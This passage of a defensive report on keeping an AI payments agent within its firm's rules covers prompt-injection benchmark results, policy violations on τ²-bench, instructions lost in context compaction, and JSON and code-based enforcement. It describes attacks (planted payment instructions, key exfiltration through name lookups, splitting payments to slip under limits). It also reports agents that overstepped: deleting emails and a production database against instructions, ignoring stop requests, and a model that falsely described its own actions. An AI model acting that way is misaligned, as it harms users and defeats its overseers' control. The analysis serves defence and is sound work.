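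$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w(a_0(c), c).$$

An attacker who can search through a set $A$ of texts needs only one that works, so the rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_{a \in A} w(a, c).$$

If $A$ includes the prepared texts, the second rate is at least as high as the first, and it never falls as $A$ grows. A defence that recognises every prepared text has an attack success rate of 0% on the fixed test, but the rate could still be 100% against the search. AgentDojo supports a small version of the second formula by counting a case as broken if any attack in a collection succeeds.

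Fixed attacks also become outdated. They were written to beat an earlier model, and once they are published, developers of defences can study or train on them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting new ones. Help Net Security reports an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, who ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then attacked it with three methods it hadn't seen. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 hard cases against the model trained on the larger collection, and in 11 of 40 against the one trained on the smaller collection. Forty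 cases is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think this is partly because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times.

Their own remedy rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard cases. The remedy is a real improvement, but the results against off-the-shelf attacks overstate it.

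### How current models stand

Developers' own figures are hard to compare. In a spring 2026 survey, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), including some with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one setting, and Google published none.

Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs red-teaming competitions, provides the closest thing to a common benchmark. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions on indirect prompt injection, covering coding, computer use and tool use. The main figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the attacker's goals. The table lists this figure alongside results for each setting, with older models first.

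| Model | Setting and tester | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding, developer's test | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use through a graphical interface, developer's test, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
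| Claude Opus 5 | browser, developer's test | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* |
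| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's public tracker | not stated | 64.7% | Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The best models have improved quickly. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, had an attack success rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts, and the rate fell to 2.0% with Opus 5 in July. Astra's rate is less than a third of its predecessor's. On the public tracker, which Gray Swan launched in late 2026 and says it funds independently, Anthropic's models come close behind Google's. Open-weight models, the kind a firm would choose to keep its payment data on its own machines, have the weakest results.

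How often attacks on Opus 4.6 succeed depends on the setting. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, nearly one attempt in five succeeded, and the attacker got through by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards. A payments agent that clicks through a bank's website is closer to the second setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference by route. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, while attacks through tools and outside content, which is how a bill reaches a payments agent, worked more often.

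The formula for repeated attempts overestimates the success rates measured for Opus 4.5. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 38% of the time, and at least once in a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. So some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and repetition helps the attacker less than the formula predicts, although the success rate for a hundred attempts was still thirteen times the rate for one.

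Success rates also depend on what is counted. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, averaged over queries, up from 96.23%. If attempts are independent, a 0.21% chance of success per query becomes a 3% chance of at least one success over 15 queries and 50% over about 330. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in this test, so the score is weaker evidence about other kinds of attackers. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% against the model alone. The share of environments where at least one attack succeeded could be a good deal higher.

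### Do rates near zero make the problem history?

The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser. If a model resists every attack in 129 scenarios, a firm might reasonably ask why it should pay for enforcement outside the model.

If an agent only drafts replies that a person reads before sending, an occasional hijacking just produces a bad draft. The best models also now resist attackers who send the same old text to everyone, which is the kind of attack that fixed tests measure. If a firm has to rely on the model's judgement anyway, choosing a stronger model probably helps more than rewording the prompt. Spotlighting removed about a fifth of successful attacks in the test by Yu and colleagues, while moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra removed more than two thirds on Gray Swan's set. The tests differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

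The case is much weaker for an agent that can move money. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, because attackers choose which attacks to try. A test that Anthropic commissioned of the automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code, recorded a 0.00% attack success rate over 72 scenarios run ten times each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

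Gray Swan's set has a milder form of the same weakness. Its attacks come from competitions held by April 2026, and Astra came out in September, so the attackers were not adapting to Astra. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark to have successfully attacked the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, whose attack success rate on Gray Swan's tracker was only 2.5% within 15 attempts. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such weaknesses, and its claim needs independent confirmation, but experience with earlier defences would lead us to expect this result.

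The damage from one successful attack matters as much as the success rate. Suppose the firm's account holds 200,000 euros and its agent runs on a model with a 2.0% attack success rate over 15 attempts. That is about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts are independent and equally likely to work. If a successful injection can empty the account, each hostile bill is worth about 270 euros to the attacker on average and costs almost nothing to send. If software outside the model limits unconfirmed payments to 500 euros a day, as R2 requires, the same bill is worth about 67 cents.

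Writing R2 in the prompt doesn't give the firm that ceiling, because R1 and R2 then depend on the same model reading the same input. Text that gets the model to ignore one can also include an instruction to ignore the other. R3 has no equivalent of a daily limit, because a single email can contain the whole customer list and nobody can recall it.

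## How well do models keep a prompt policy when nobody attacks?

On most days nobody plants an instruction in the payments agent's bills, but the agent must still keep the firm's four rules. Customer service is convenient for testing this because shops and airlines have long policy documents and a program can check what the agent changed in the database. In one test, an agent with no attacker and no outside check broke the policy in about two thirds of the changes it made to airline bookings, though that figure depends heavily on how one reads a single clause.

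### τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that gives an agent a written policy in its prompt, a set of tools and a customer to serve. A second language model plays the customer, following a script the agent can't see. In the airline setting, the agent has six tools for reading and six for writing to a database of 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. Among other rules, the agent may not modify basic-economy bookings and must get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing anything. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

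The firm needs its agent to succeed every time, so the benchmark reports pass^k, the chance that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. If the agent completes a task in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and the score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five gets 80% at $k=1$, 60% at $k=2$ and 0% at $k=5$.

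Yu and colleagues ran gemma-4-26B, the open-weight model from their AgentDojo tests, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^k score was 39.2% at $k=1$ and 20.0% at $k=5$, so it completed ten tasks in all five runs. If every task had the same 39.2% chance of success and runs were independent, pass^5 would be below 1%. The agent is evidently reliable on a few tasks and poor on many others. The simulated customer also causes some failures. Barres and colleagues had people read a sample of conversations, and these reviewers found that the customer had made the task impossible in 13% of airline cases and 12% of retail cases.

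Task success is a poor measure of whether an agent follows its policy. If an agent cancels a booking without asking the customer, and the customer would have said yes, the database still ends up in the right state. Yu and colleagues found at least one policy violation in 52 of the 239 retail runs that the benchmark scored as successes, and in 17 of the 98 such airline runs.

### How often the agent broke the policy

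To count violations directly, Yu and colleagues wrote part of each policy as code, with 16 clauses for the airline and 11 for the shop. A program then replayed the recorded conversations and checked every call to a tool that changes the database. Nothing had enforced these rules while the agent was working. Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Llama-3.3-70B.

| Agent and setting | State-changing calls | Violations if each change needs its own confirmation | Violations if one "yes" covers an announced batch |
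|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-26B, airline | 353 | 66.3% (234) | 36.8% |
| gemma-4-26B, retail | 611 | 30.8% (188) | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, airline | 413 | 86.9% (359) | 80.9% |

The last two columns describe the same conversations under two readings of the policy. Suppose the agent tells a customer that it will change her flight and add a bag, and she says yes. Under the stricter reading, her "yes" covers only the first change, so the second is a violation, while under the looser reading it covers both. About 104 of gemma's 234 airline violations, and more than half of its retail violations, no longer count as violations under the looser reading. Yu and colleagues think the wording supports the stricter reading, but many human employees would probably have followed the looser one.

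So a large part of the 66.3% reflects disagreement about what the policy means. The firm's R2 has the same gap. If the user approves a list of three 400-euro bills, R2 doesn't settle whether that covers all three payments or the agent has to ask again before the second. The operator can leave this undecided in a prompt, but the model then decides it separately in every conversation. Writing R2 as code or measuring compliance with it requires choosing one reading. Letting one approval cover the whole list is safe enough for payments if the user has seen every account and amount on it.

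Other clauses were debatable too. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recheck 159 calls, a sample in which violations were overrepresented. Its verdict differed from the checking program's on 77 of them. They traced 43 of these differences to interpretation and 30 to factual mistakes by Claude. The checking program also counted ten cabin changes that the policy seems to allow among its 234 airline violations. Without them, the rate would be 63.5%. But the program does not check clauses that nobody encoded, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

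Even 36.8% is far too high for an agent that handles money. The most common violation in both settings was making an irreversible change without the required confirmation. The payments agent would break R2 if it did this.

These rates don't show how well the best models do. GPT-4.1, a leading OpenAI model in spring 2025, completed 56% of airline tasks and 74% of retail tasks in Barres and colleagues' tests, compared with 39.2% and 52.4% for gemma. The comparison is rough because the simulated customers ran on different models. Models have improved a great deal since then, and I expect a current frontier model would break fewer of the airline's rules. But frontier models still lose track of rules in long sessions, and at least one recent model got worse at staying within its instructions.

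### Long policies and long sessions

The more rules a prompt contains, the more likely a model is to break at least one. If a model keeps each of 16 rules 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, it breaks at least one rule in 28% of runs. Adding rules may also make each one harder to keep. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), Dente, Satriani and Papotti found that coding agents violate structural constraints more often as the number of requirements grows. The number of steps also matters. In τ²-bench's telephone support setting, the success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

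Rules can also lose influence while they are still in the model's input. *Governance Decay* cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which prohibitions weakened as the conversation went on. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text.

In a long enough session, the rule may disappear. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent has filled most of it, the surrounding software usually performs compaction: it asks a model to summarise the work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary. Because the summary is meant to keep the task going, it tends to retain the goal, the progress and the next steps, and may omit an instruction such as "don't touch the archive folder".

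Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested this on leading models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing from the tenth. The figures are rough because the test used only two programs and models differed a lot.

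When a conversation is compacted into a summary, the loss of a rule is hard to notice. Compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agent could reread its files to find out where it was. It couldn't recover the rules that way, because they existed only in the deleted conversation. In recordings of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

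A model may still behave well after it has lost a rule. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent misbehaves in that situation. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. They let the session grow to 100,000 tokens, compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything.

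The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 summaries still contained the rule, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among those whose summaries had omitted it. The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the final message, so they are not 100 independent trials, but a rise from zero to 30 is unlikely to be due to chance.

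When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. A summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In one session, the summary had turned "suggest deletions" into a task of deleting promotional mail, so the repeated rule would conflict with the goal the model had just read.

In wider tests with mostly open-weight models, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Shorter sessions helped, and so did a separate program step that used a model to copy the user's constraints from the conversation and attach them to the summary. With that step, over 90% of the constraints survived, and the model chose the compliant answer in 93 to 96% of test questions.

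Where a rule is written also affects whether it survives compaction. OpenCode, the agent software that Salle and colleagues used, gives the model the system prompt again after each compaction, so the text of R1 to R4 would survive. An instruction the user typed in the chat, such as "don't pay Miller until I've spoken to them", might not. Applying R1 also requires facts from the conversation. If the summary lists a supplier's account without recording whether the number came from the user or from a bill, the model can no longer determine whether R1 allows the payment.

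### An inbox in February 2026

Wang and colleagues modelled their experiment on a real incident. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction, she explained in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces.

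The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, the last in capitals, but it continued until she ran to the computer and stopped it there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes this as Yue's own report. She was also unsure of part of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something.

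Compaction plausibly explains the first deletions, especially since the experiment later produced the same behaviour. It doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because Yue sent those after the deletions had begun.

### When a rule gets in the way of the task

Following a policy can conflict with finishing the task, because having to ask first delays the task and a ban on an action may prevent it. Users can add to this conflict by wanting something the policy forbids. Some airline violations on τ²-bench were cancellations of this kind. The benchmark is weak evidence about how much a pushy customer adds. In its telephone-support setting, agents did better with a patient office worker than with an anxious retired librarian who interrupts a lot, but they did no better with customers who had no described personality than with the librarian.

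For frontier models, the clearest sign of this conflict is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but decided not to release. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, internal tests found problems with "scope authorization". The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use external tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times gave a false account of what it had done.

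Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness and was better at finishing hard tasks without help. In this case, a more capable model was worse at staying within its authority, but this is only one model and the press reports give no violation rates. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for public releases (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), so the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that it was worse than other companies' models.

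The false reports matter for R2 in particular. If the agent says the user confirmed a payment, the firm should look for the user's own message rather than rely on the agent's account.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a customer's live production database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, said publicly that the agent had ignored his instruction to change nothing during a code freeze. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives a different cause: the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, was configured too broadly and gave the agent write access to production data during a development task.

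Both accounts can be true. Lemkin's explains why the agent attempted the deletion after he had told it to change nothing, and the other explains why the attempt succeeded. A better model or a clearer instruction might have prevented the attempt. Read-only access to the production database would have blocked the deletion even if the model had ignored the instruction.

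## What can a policy written as structured data guarantee?

In a policy written as structured data, the operator fills in named fields in a JSON file, a YAML file (a similar format with less punctuation) or a web form, and a fixed program checks each tool call against them. For example, a single value in a configuration file can set access to a database to read-only, and the database software checks that value before each write. The operator doesn't have to write code, but a rule can refer only to facts the program already collects.

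The simplest field is a tool allowlist, which names the tools an agent may call. Other fields restrict the arguments it passes to those tools. They can set a range for an amount, a pattern for an email address, a folder that must contain every file path, or a set of internet domains the agent may contact.

Attribute rules add facts about the agent and its session. In *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), rules can refer to the agent's identity, properties of the tool, the arguments, the target address and the session history. The operator sets the rules in a form or a small rule language, and a server answers each tool call with allow, deny or review. R3 could then be one rule with three conditions: the session has read untrusted text, the message contains customer data, and the address is outside the firm. The server would still need information about which records are customer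 data, which no form can supply. *AgentGuard* reports no tests against attacks. A small client inside the agent's own software carries out the server's decisions, so an agent that can run code on the same machine might be able to bypass the client and call a tool directly.

### The planted payment against a JSON rule

The firm could write R1 and a limit on each payment as follows, with two invented account numbers:

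```json
{
  "tool": "send_money",
  "effect": "allow",
  "arguments": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["recipient", "amount"],
    "properties": {
      "recipient": { "enum": ["NL-0417", "DE-2290"] },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500 }
    }
  }
}
```

The entries under "arguments" use JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing what a piece of JSON may contain. Suppose the planted instruction works on the model, which then proposes a payment of 400 euros to account XX-9051. The checking program does the following:

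1. It parses the call into a tool name and two arguments.
2. It finds the one rule for the payment tool.
3. It looks for XX-9051 in the list of recipients and doesn't find it.
4. It compares 400 with the limit, which the payment meets. The rule needs both conditions, so it doesn't match.
5. No other rule allows the payment, so the program refuses it and returns an error to the model. The bank receives nothing.

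None of these steps uses the text of the bill, so however an attacker words it, the result is either a payment that the rule allows or a refusal. No wording can therefore lead to a payment to an unlisted account, a guarantee that training has not achieved for a prompt policy. This holds as long as the list is right, the program has no bugs and handles every payment, and the agent can't edit the file.

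Small omissions can still break the rule. In JSON Schema, "maximum" applies only to numbers, so without the "type" entry for the amount, a call with the text "9000" as the amount would pass, and a payment tool that accepts text might convert it to a number. Without the "required" entry, a call with no recipient would pass.

### Progent's rules and results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuller version of this design. It wraps each of the agent's tools in a check that applies rules written in JSON. A rule contains an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for when Progent blocks the call. Conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list, match a text pattern, measure the length of an array, and combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not".

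When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call. Suppose the firm forbids payments over 500 euros, with "ask the user" as the fallback, and allows payments to its listed accounts. Progent allows a payment of 400 euros to a listed supplier and asks the user about one of 600 euros. The planted payment of 400 euros matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it.

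In an earlier version of the paper, each rule also had a priority number, and Progent checked rules with higher numbers first. The firm could let tax payments exceed the limit by giving an allow rule for the tax office a higher priority than the forbid rule. Exceptions like this are convenient, but anyone reading the forbid rule has to check whether a higher-priority rule overrides it.

The fallback can end the run, ask the user, or return a message to the model. Shi and colleagues normally return a message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the user's task by other means. In a test with an agent for medical records, they forbade the tool that deletes a database. After a refusal, the agent rewrote its code without the deletion and finished the task. An agent could also get around a spending limit this way. If a payment of 600 euros is refused for being over the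 limit, the agent may try two payments of 300.

Rules can also conflict in ways their author didn't intend. The earlier version included an overlap analyser, which used a solver to check, for every pair of rules for the same tool, whether any call could satisfy both rules' conditions. If so, it warned the author. The latest version no longer describes this analyser but still uses a solver to compare policies. This is useful when somebody edits the file, because if the solver finds no call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses, the edit has given the agent no new permissions.

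Progent's best-known results come from AgentDojo. In the latest version, a language model, not a person, writes the rules for each task, and these rules reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Adding human review of the rules reduced it to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who never allows payments to arbitrary recipients and always rejects an attacker's address. They also left out two attacks that steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't block a choice that the task permits.

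They tested fully hand-written rules on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the attacker can add a malicious tool to the agent's set. A list of trusted tools reduced attack success to 0%, almost by definition, because the attacks need the malicious tool and the list excludes it. In the earlier version, where a language model wrote the rules, 7.3% of attacks succeeded, mostly because the malicious tools had names and descriptions much like those of real ones, which wouldn't mislead a developer who knows which tools the firm installed.

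The result with hand-written policies shows that the check works, but not that people write good rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point, because its guarantees depend heavily on policies being correct and complete, and people easily get them wrong. It also points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so no rule applies if a planted instruction makes the agent give the user false information in its final message.

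### A coding agent's permission file

Many developers already use policies of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads rules from a settings file. According to Anthropic, an allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code request confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A broad deny rule therefore can't have exceptions, and a broad ask rule makes Claude Code request confirmation even for a command that a narrower allow rule covers.

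Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in the prompt or in the project's instruction file affect what the model attempts, but they don't change what Claude Code permits. Anthropic also says that if the user adds or removes a rule while the agent is working, the change applies from the next tool call.

The order is more complicated for firms that build their own agents with Anthropic's development kit. Anthropic lists six steps: hooks (the firm's own code), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and a callback, which is a function the firm supplies to decide the remaining cases. The "bypass" mode approves a call at the fourth step, so if the firm had put R1 in the callback, the payment would go through without the check. The kit prints a warning when it detects that calls may never reach the callback, but a deny rule or a hook is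 a safer place for a prohibition.

Other products use the same words differently. In Docker's agent software, the mode the user chose overrides an ask rule written by the agent's author, so that rule doesn't prompt a user who picks autonomous mode. An author can also make autonomous mode the default, which applies unless the user has expressed a preference. A firm that downloads a configuration from elsewhere has to read it and know how the program resolves conflicts.

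### Rules about the text of a command

Argument rules work well for payments because the recipient and the amount are separate fields with clear meanings. They work less well for shell commands, because a command is a single string that can start almost any program, and a pattern can only match the text.

In the Claude Code case mentioned earlier, the agent could run a network diagnostic command without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys from a local settings file and run the command with the keys in its argument, the name of a computer to contact. The command tests whether that computer responds, but first it looks up the computer's address by sending the name to a name server. The name server belonged to the attacker, who received the keys as part of the name.

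The rule recognised the command correctly but did not restrict its argument. According to the paper, the agent may not have needed every shell command, with arbitrary arguments, at every point in its work. Limiting the argument to the firm's own computers would have stopped this attack, but a rule that restricted network connections and did not cover name lookups would not have.

Programs that run other programs are even harder to control. If the firm permits a command that runs a Python script, the command's effects depend on the script, which the agent may have just written. A pattern can also be too strict. For example, a rule against any command containing "delete" would block a harmless search for that word.

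For this reason Claude Code also has a sandbox, which the operating system enforces. A University of Vermont guide explains that the sandbox covers shell commands and every program they start, but not the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which only the permission rules control. To keep the agent out of a folder, an administrator therefore has to set both a permission rule and a sandbox restriction. A user can't override a deny rule that the organisation manages, but in the sandbox's settings, permission to read a path overrides a ban on reading it, so users can widen their own access. Both boundaries are written as structured data, but the sandbox's is stronger because it applies to the file that a program tries to open, however the command was worded.

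### Constraints while the model writes the call

A program can also apply rules before a tool call exists, while the model is still producing it. Providers of language models offer this as schema-constrained output. At each step the program works out the set $V_t$ of tokens that could still lead to valid output, removes all others, and rescales the remaining probabilities:

$$p'(y_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(y_t)}{\sum_{v \in V_t} p(v)} & \text{if } y_t \in V_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

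If the model finishes its output, the result is guaranteed to fit the schema. The call names a permitted tool and includes every required argument, each with the right type. A schema that requires only that the recipient be text and the amount be a number permits the planted payment, because the attacker's account number is valid text.

The firm could list its two supplier accounts in the schema as the only permitted recipients. The model then can't produce the attacker's account number, but it may pay the wrong supplier instead. Suppose each account number is a single token and, after reading the bill, the model gives the attacker's account a probability of 97%, one supplier 2% and the other 1%. With the attacker's account removed, the suppliers get 67% and 33%. The agent now pays 400 euros to a supplier that may not be owed anything, and the log shows an ordinary valid payment. A check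 after generation would have refused the original call and recorded the attempt. Adding a "no payment" option to the schema helps only if the model gives it a reasonable probability.

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, applied security policies to diffusion language models. These models don't write from left to right. They start with a sequence of noise or blanks and refine all of it over many steps. At each step, the method, called CoDA, takes the model's most likely draft of the whole output and finds the parts that the policy covers, such as the tool name and the recipient. It then replaces the model's predictions $\hat{x}$ with the closest permitted ones:

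$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{F}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \hat{x})$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of predictions that fit the policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When the policy only rules out certain tokens at a position, the solution is the same rescaling as in the formula for $p'$. Names can span several tokens. If the permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, split into "Al-ice" and "B-ob", checking each token separately would also permit "Al-ob". CoDA therefore stores the permitted names as a tree of token sequences, so only complete names pass. Because the model keeps revising the whole draft, a later part of the call can still change an earlier one.

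Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA with two diffusion models on AgentDojo, against an attacker who could revise each injection over 100 attempts. With the best policies, no attack succeeded in any of the four settings, though the agent completed somewhat fewer banking tasks. People had checked and revised these policies for each user task over several rounds, without seeing the attacks. When a language model wrote the policies in one attempt from the user's request, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in no others. These results show that CoDA enforces a good policy, but that its protection depends on the policy's quality. An ordinary check before the payment tool, with the same policy, would also block every forbidden call. With CoDA, however, the model may reach a permitted call without first being refused and having to try again.

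### Three payments of 400 euros

Suppose the firm limits each payment to 500 euros and the agent pays a listed supplier 400 euros three times in one day. Each payment passes, and 1,200 euros leave the account. R2 has failed even though the program applied its rule correctly every time. If a program checks each call separately against a limit of $L$ euros, $n$ calls can move up to $nL$ euros. A hijacked agent could empty the firm's 200,000-euro account in 400 payments of 500 euros if the attacker can collect from a listed account.

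The firm could also limit the number of payments. Allowing one payment a day of at most 500 euros would satisfy R2, but it would prevent the agent from paying a second bill for 20 euros on the same day. The number of payments is itself a fact about the past, so some program has to count them across all of the agent's runs.

R1 has a related problem. When the user says "pay the plumber" and types a new account number, the program refuses the payment, though R1 allows it, because the number isn't on the list in the file. The list is also too permissive, because it allows a payment to any past supplier when the user has asked to pay only one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task changes with each request, so its permissions have to change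 too.

Letting the agent add accounts to the list would give an attacker the same power. The update has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the user's own message. For a bank, Shi and colleagues suggest a rule that lets the payment tool accept any account a trusted address-book tool has returned. The file then contains a rule for changing the list, and other software has to run that rule.

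Despite these gaps, the format makes a policy easy to inspect. A manager who can't program can read the payment rule above and see two account numbers and a limit. If somebody raises the limit to 5,000 euros, an ordinary comparison of the two versions shows the changed line. The check is also fast, taking 2 milliseconds of a task that averaged about 13 seconds in the timings that Shi and colleagues gave in the earlier version. Long text patterns and layered exceptions make a file harder to read, so these advantages are greatest when the rules are few and simple. For R2, the firm can keep the figure of 500 in the file, where anyone can check it, but it needs a program to add up the day's payments and compare the total with it.

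## What does writing the policy as code add, and what does it cost?

A program that adds up the day's payments can be an ordinary function in a language such as Python. The agent's software calls it with the account and the amount before each payment, and acts on whether it returns allow, deny or ask. The function can query a database, keep a record of earlier calls or compare a bill with last month's, but it can also contain any kind of programming mistake.

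These functions have several names. In a coding agent, a hook is code that the agent's software runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Middleware handles every request between the agent and its tools. A validator checks the arguments of one tool. Many of these checks are simple. *ActPlane* (2026) classifies both Claude Code's hooks and the approval policies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as deterministic pattern matching on tool calls. A hook that only matches patterns can do little that a permission file can't.

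### The daily limit as a function

For R2, the firm could write the following, with amounts in cents:

```python
LIMIT = 50_000  # 500 euros

def check_daily_limit(recipient, amount, ledger, confirmations):
    if type(amount) is not int or amount <= 0:
        return "deny"
    if confirmations.use(recipient, amount):
        return "allow"
    if ledger.unconfirmed_total_today() + amount > LIMIT:
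        return "ask"
    ledger.reserve(recipient, amount)
    return "allow"
```

The call to "use" looks for the user's confirmation of this exact account and amount, then deletes the confirmation so that it can't cover a second payment. The call to "reserve" adds the payment to the day's total.

Suppose the agent again tries to pay a listed supplier 400 euros three times. Before the first payment the total is zero, and 400 is under the limit, so the function allows the payment and records it. The second payment would bring the total to 800, which is over the limit, so the function returns "ask" and the payment doesn't reach the bank unless the user confirms. The same happens with the third. Splitting a payment of 600 euros into two of 300 no longer avoids the limit.

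Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Policy Violations* that checking each step on its own can't enforce a daily limit, even if every check is accurate, because no single payment determines the day's total. The function above still runs once per payment, but it also reads a record of earlier payments.

Writing the function also forces the firm to decide things that R2 leaves open. In this version, payments the user has confirmed don't count toward the 500 euros. The firm also has to choose the time zone for "today".

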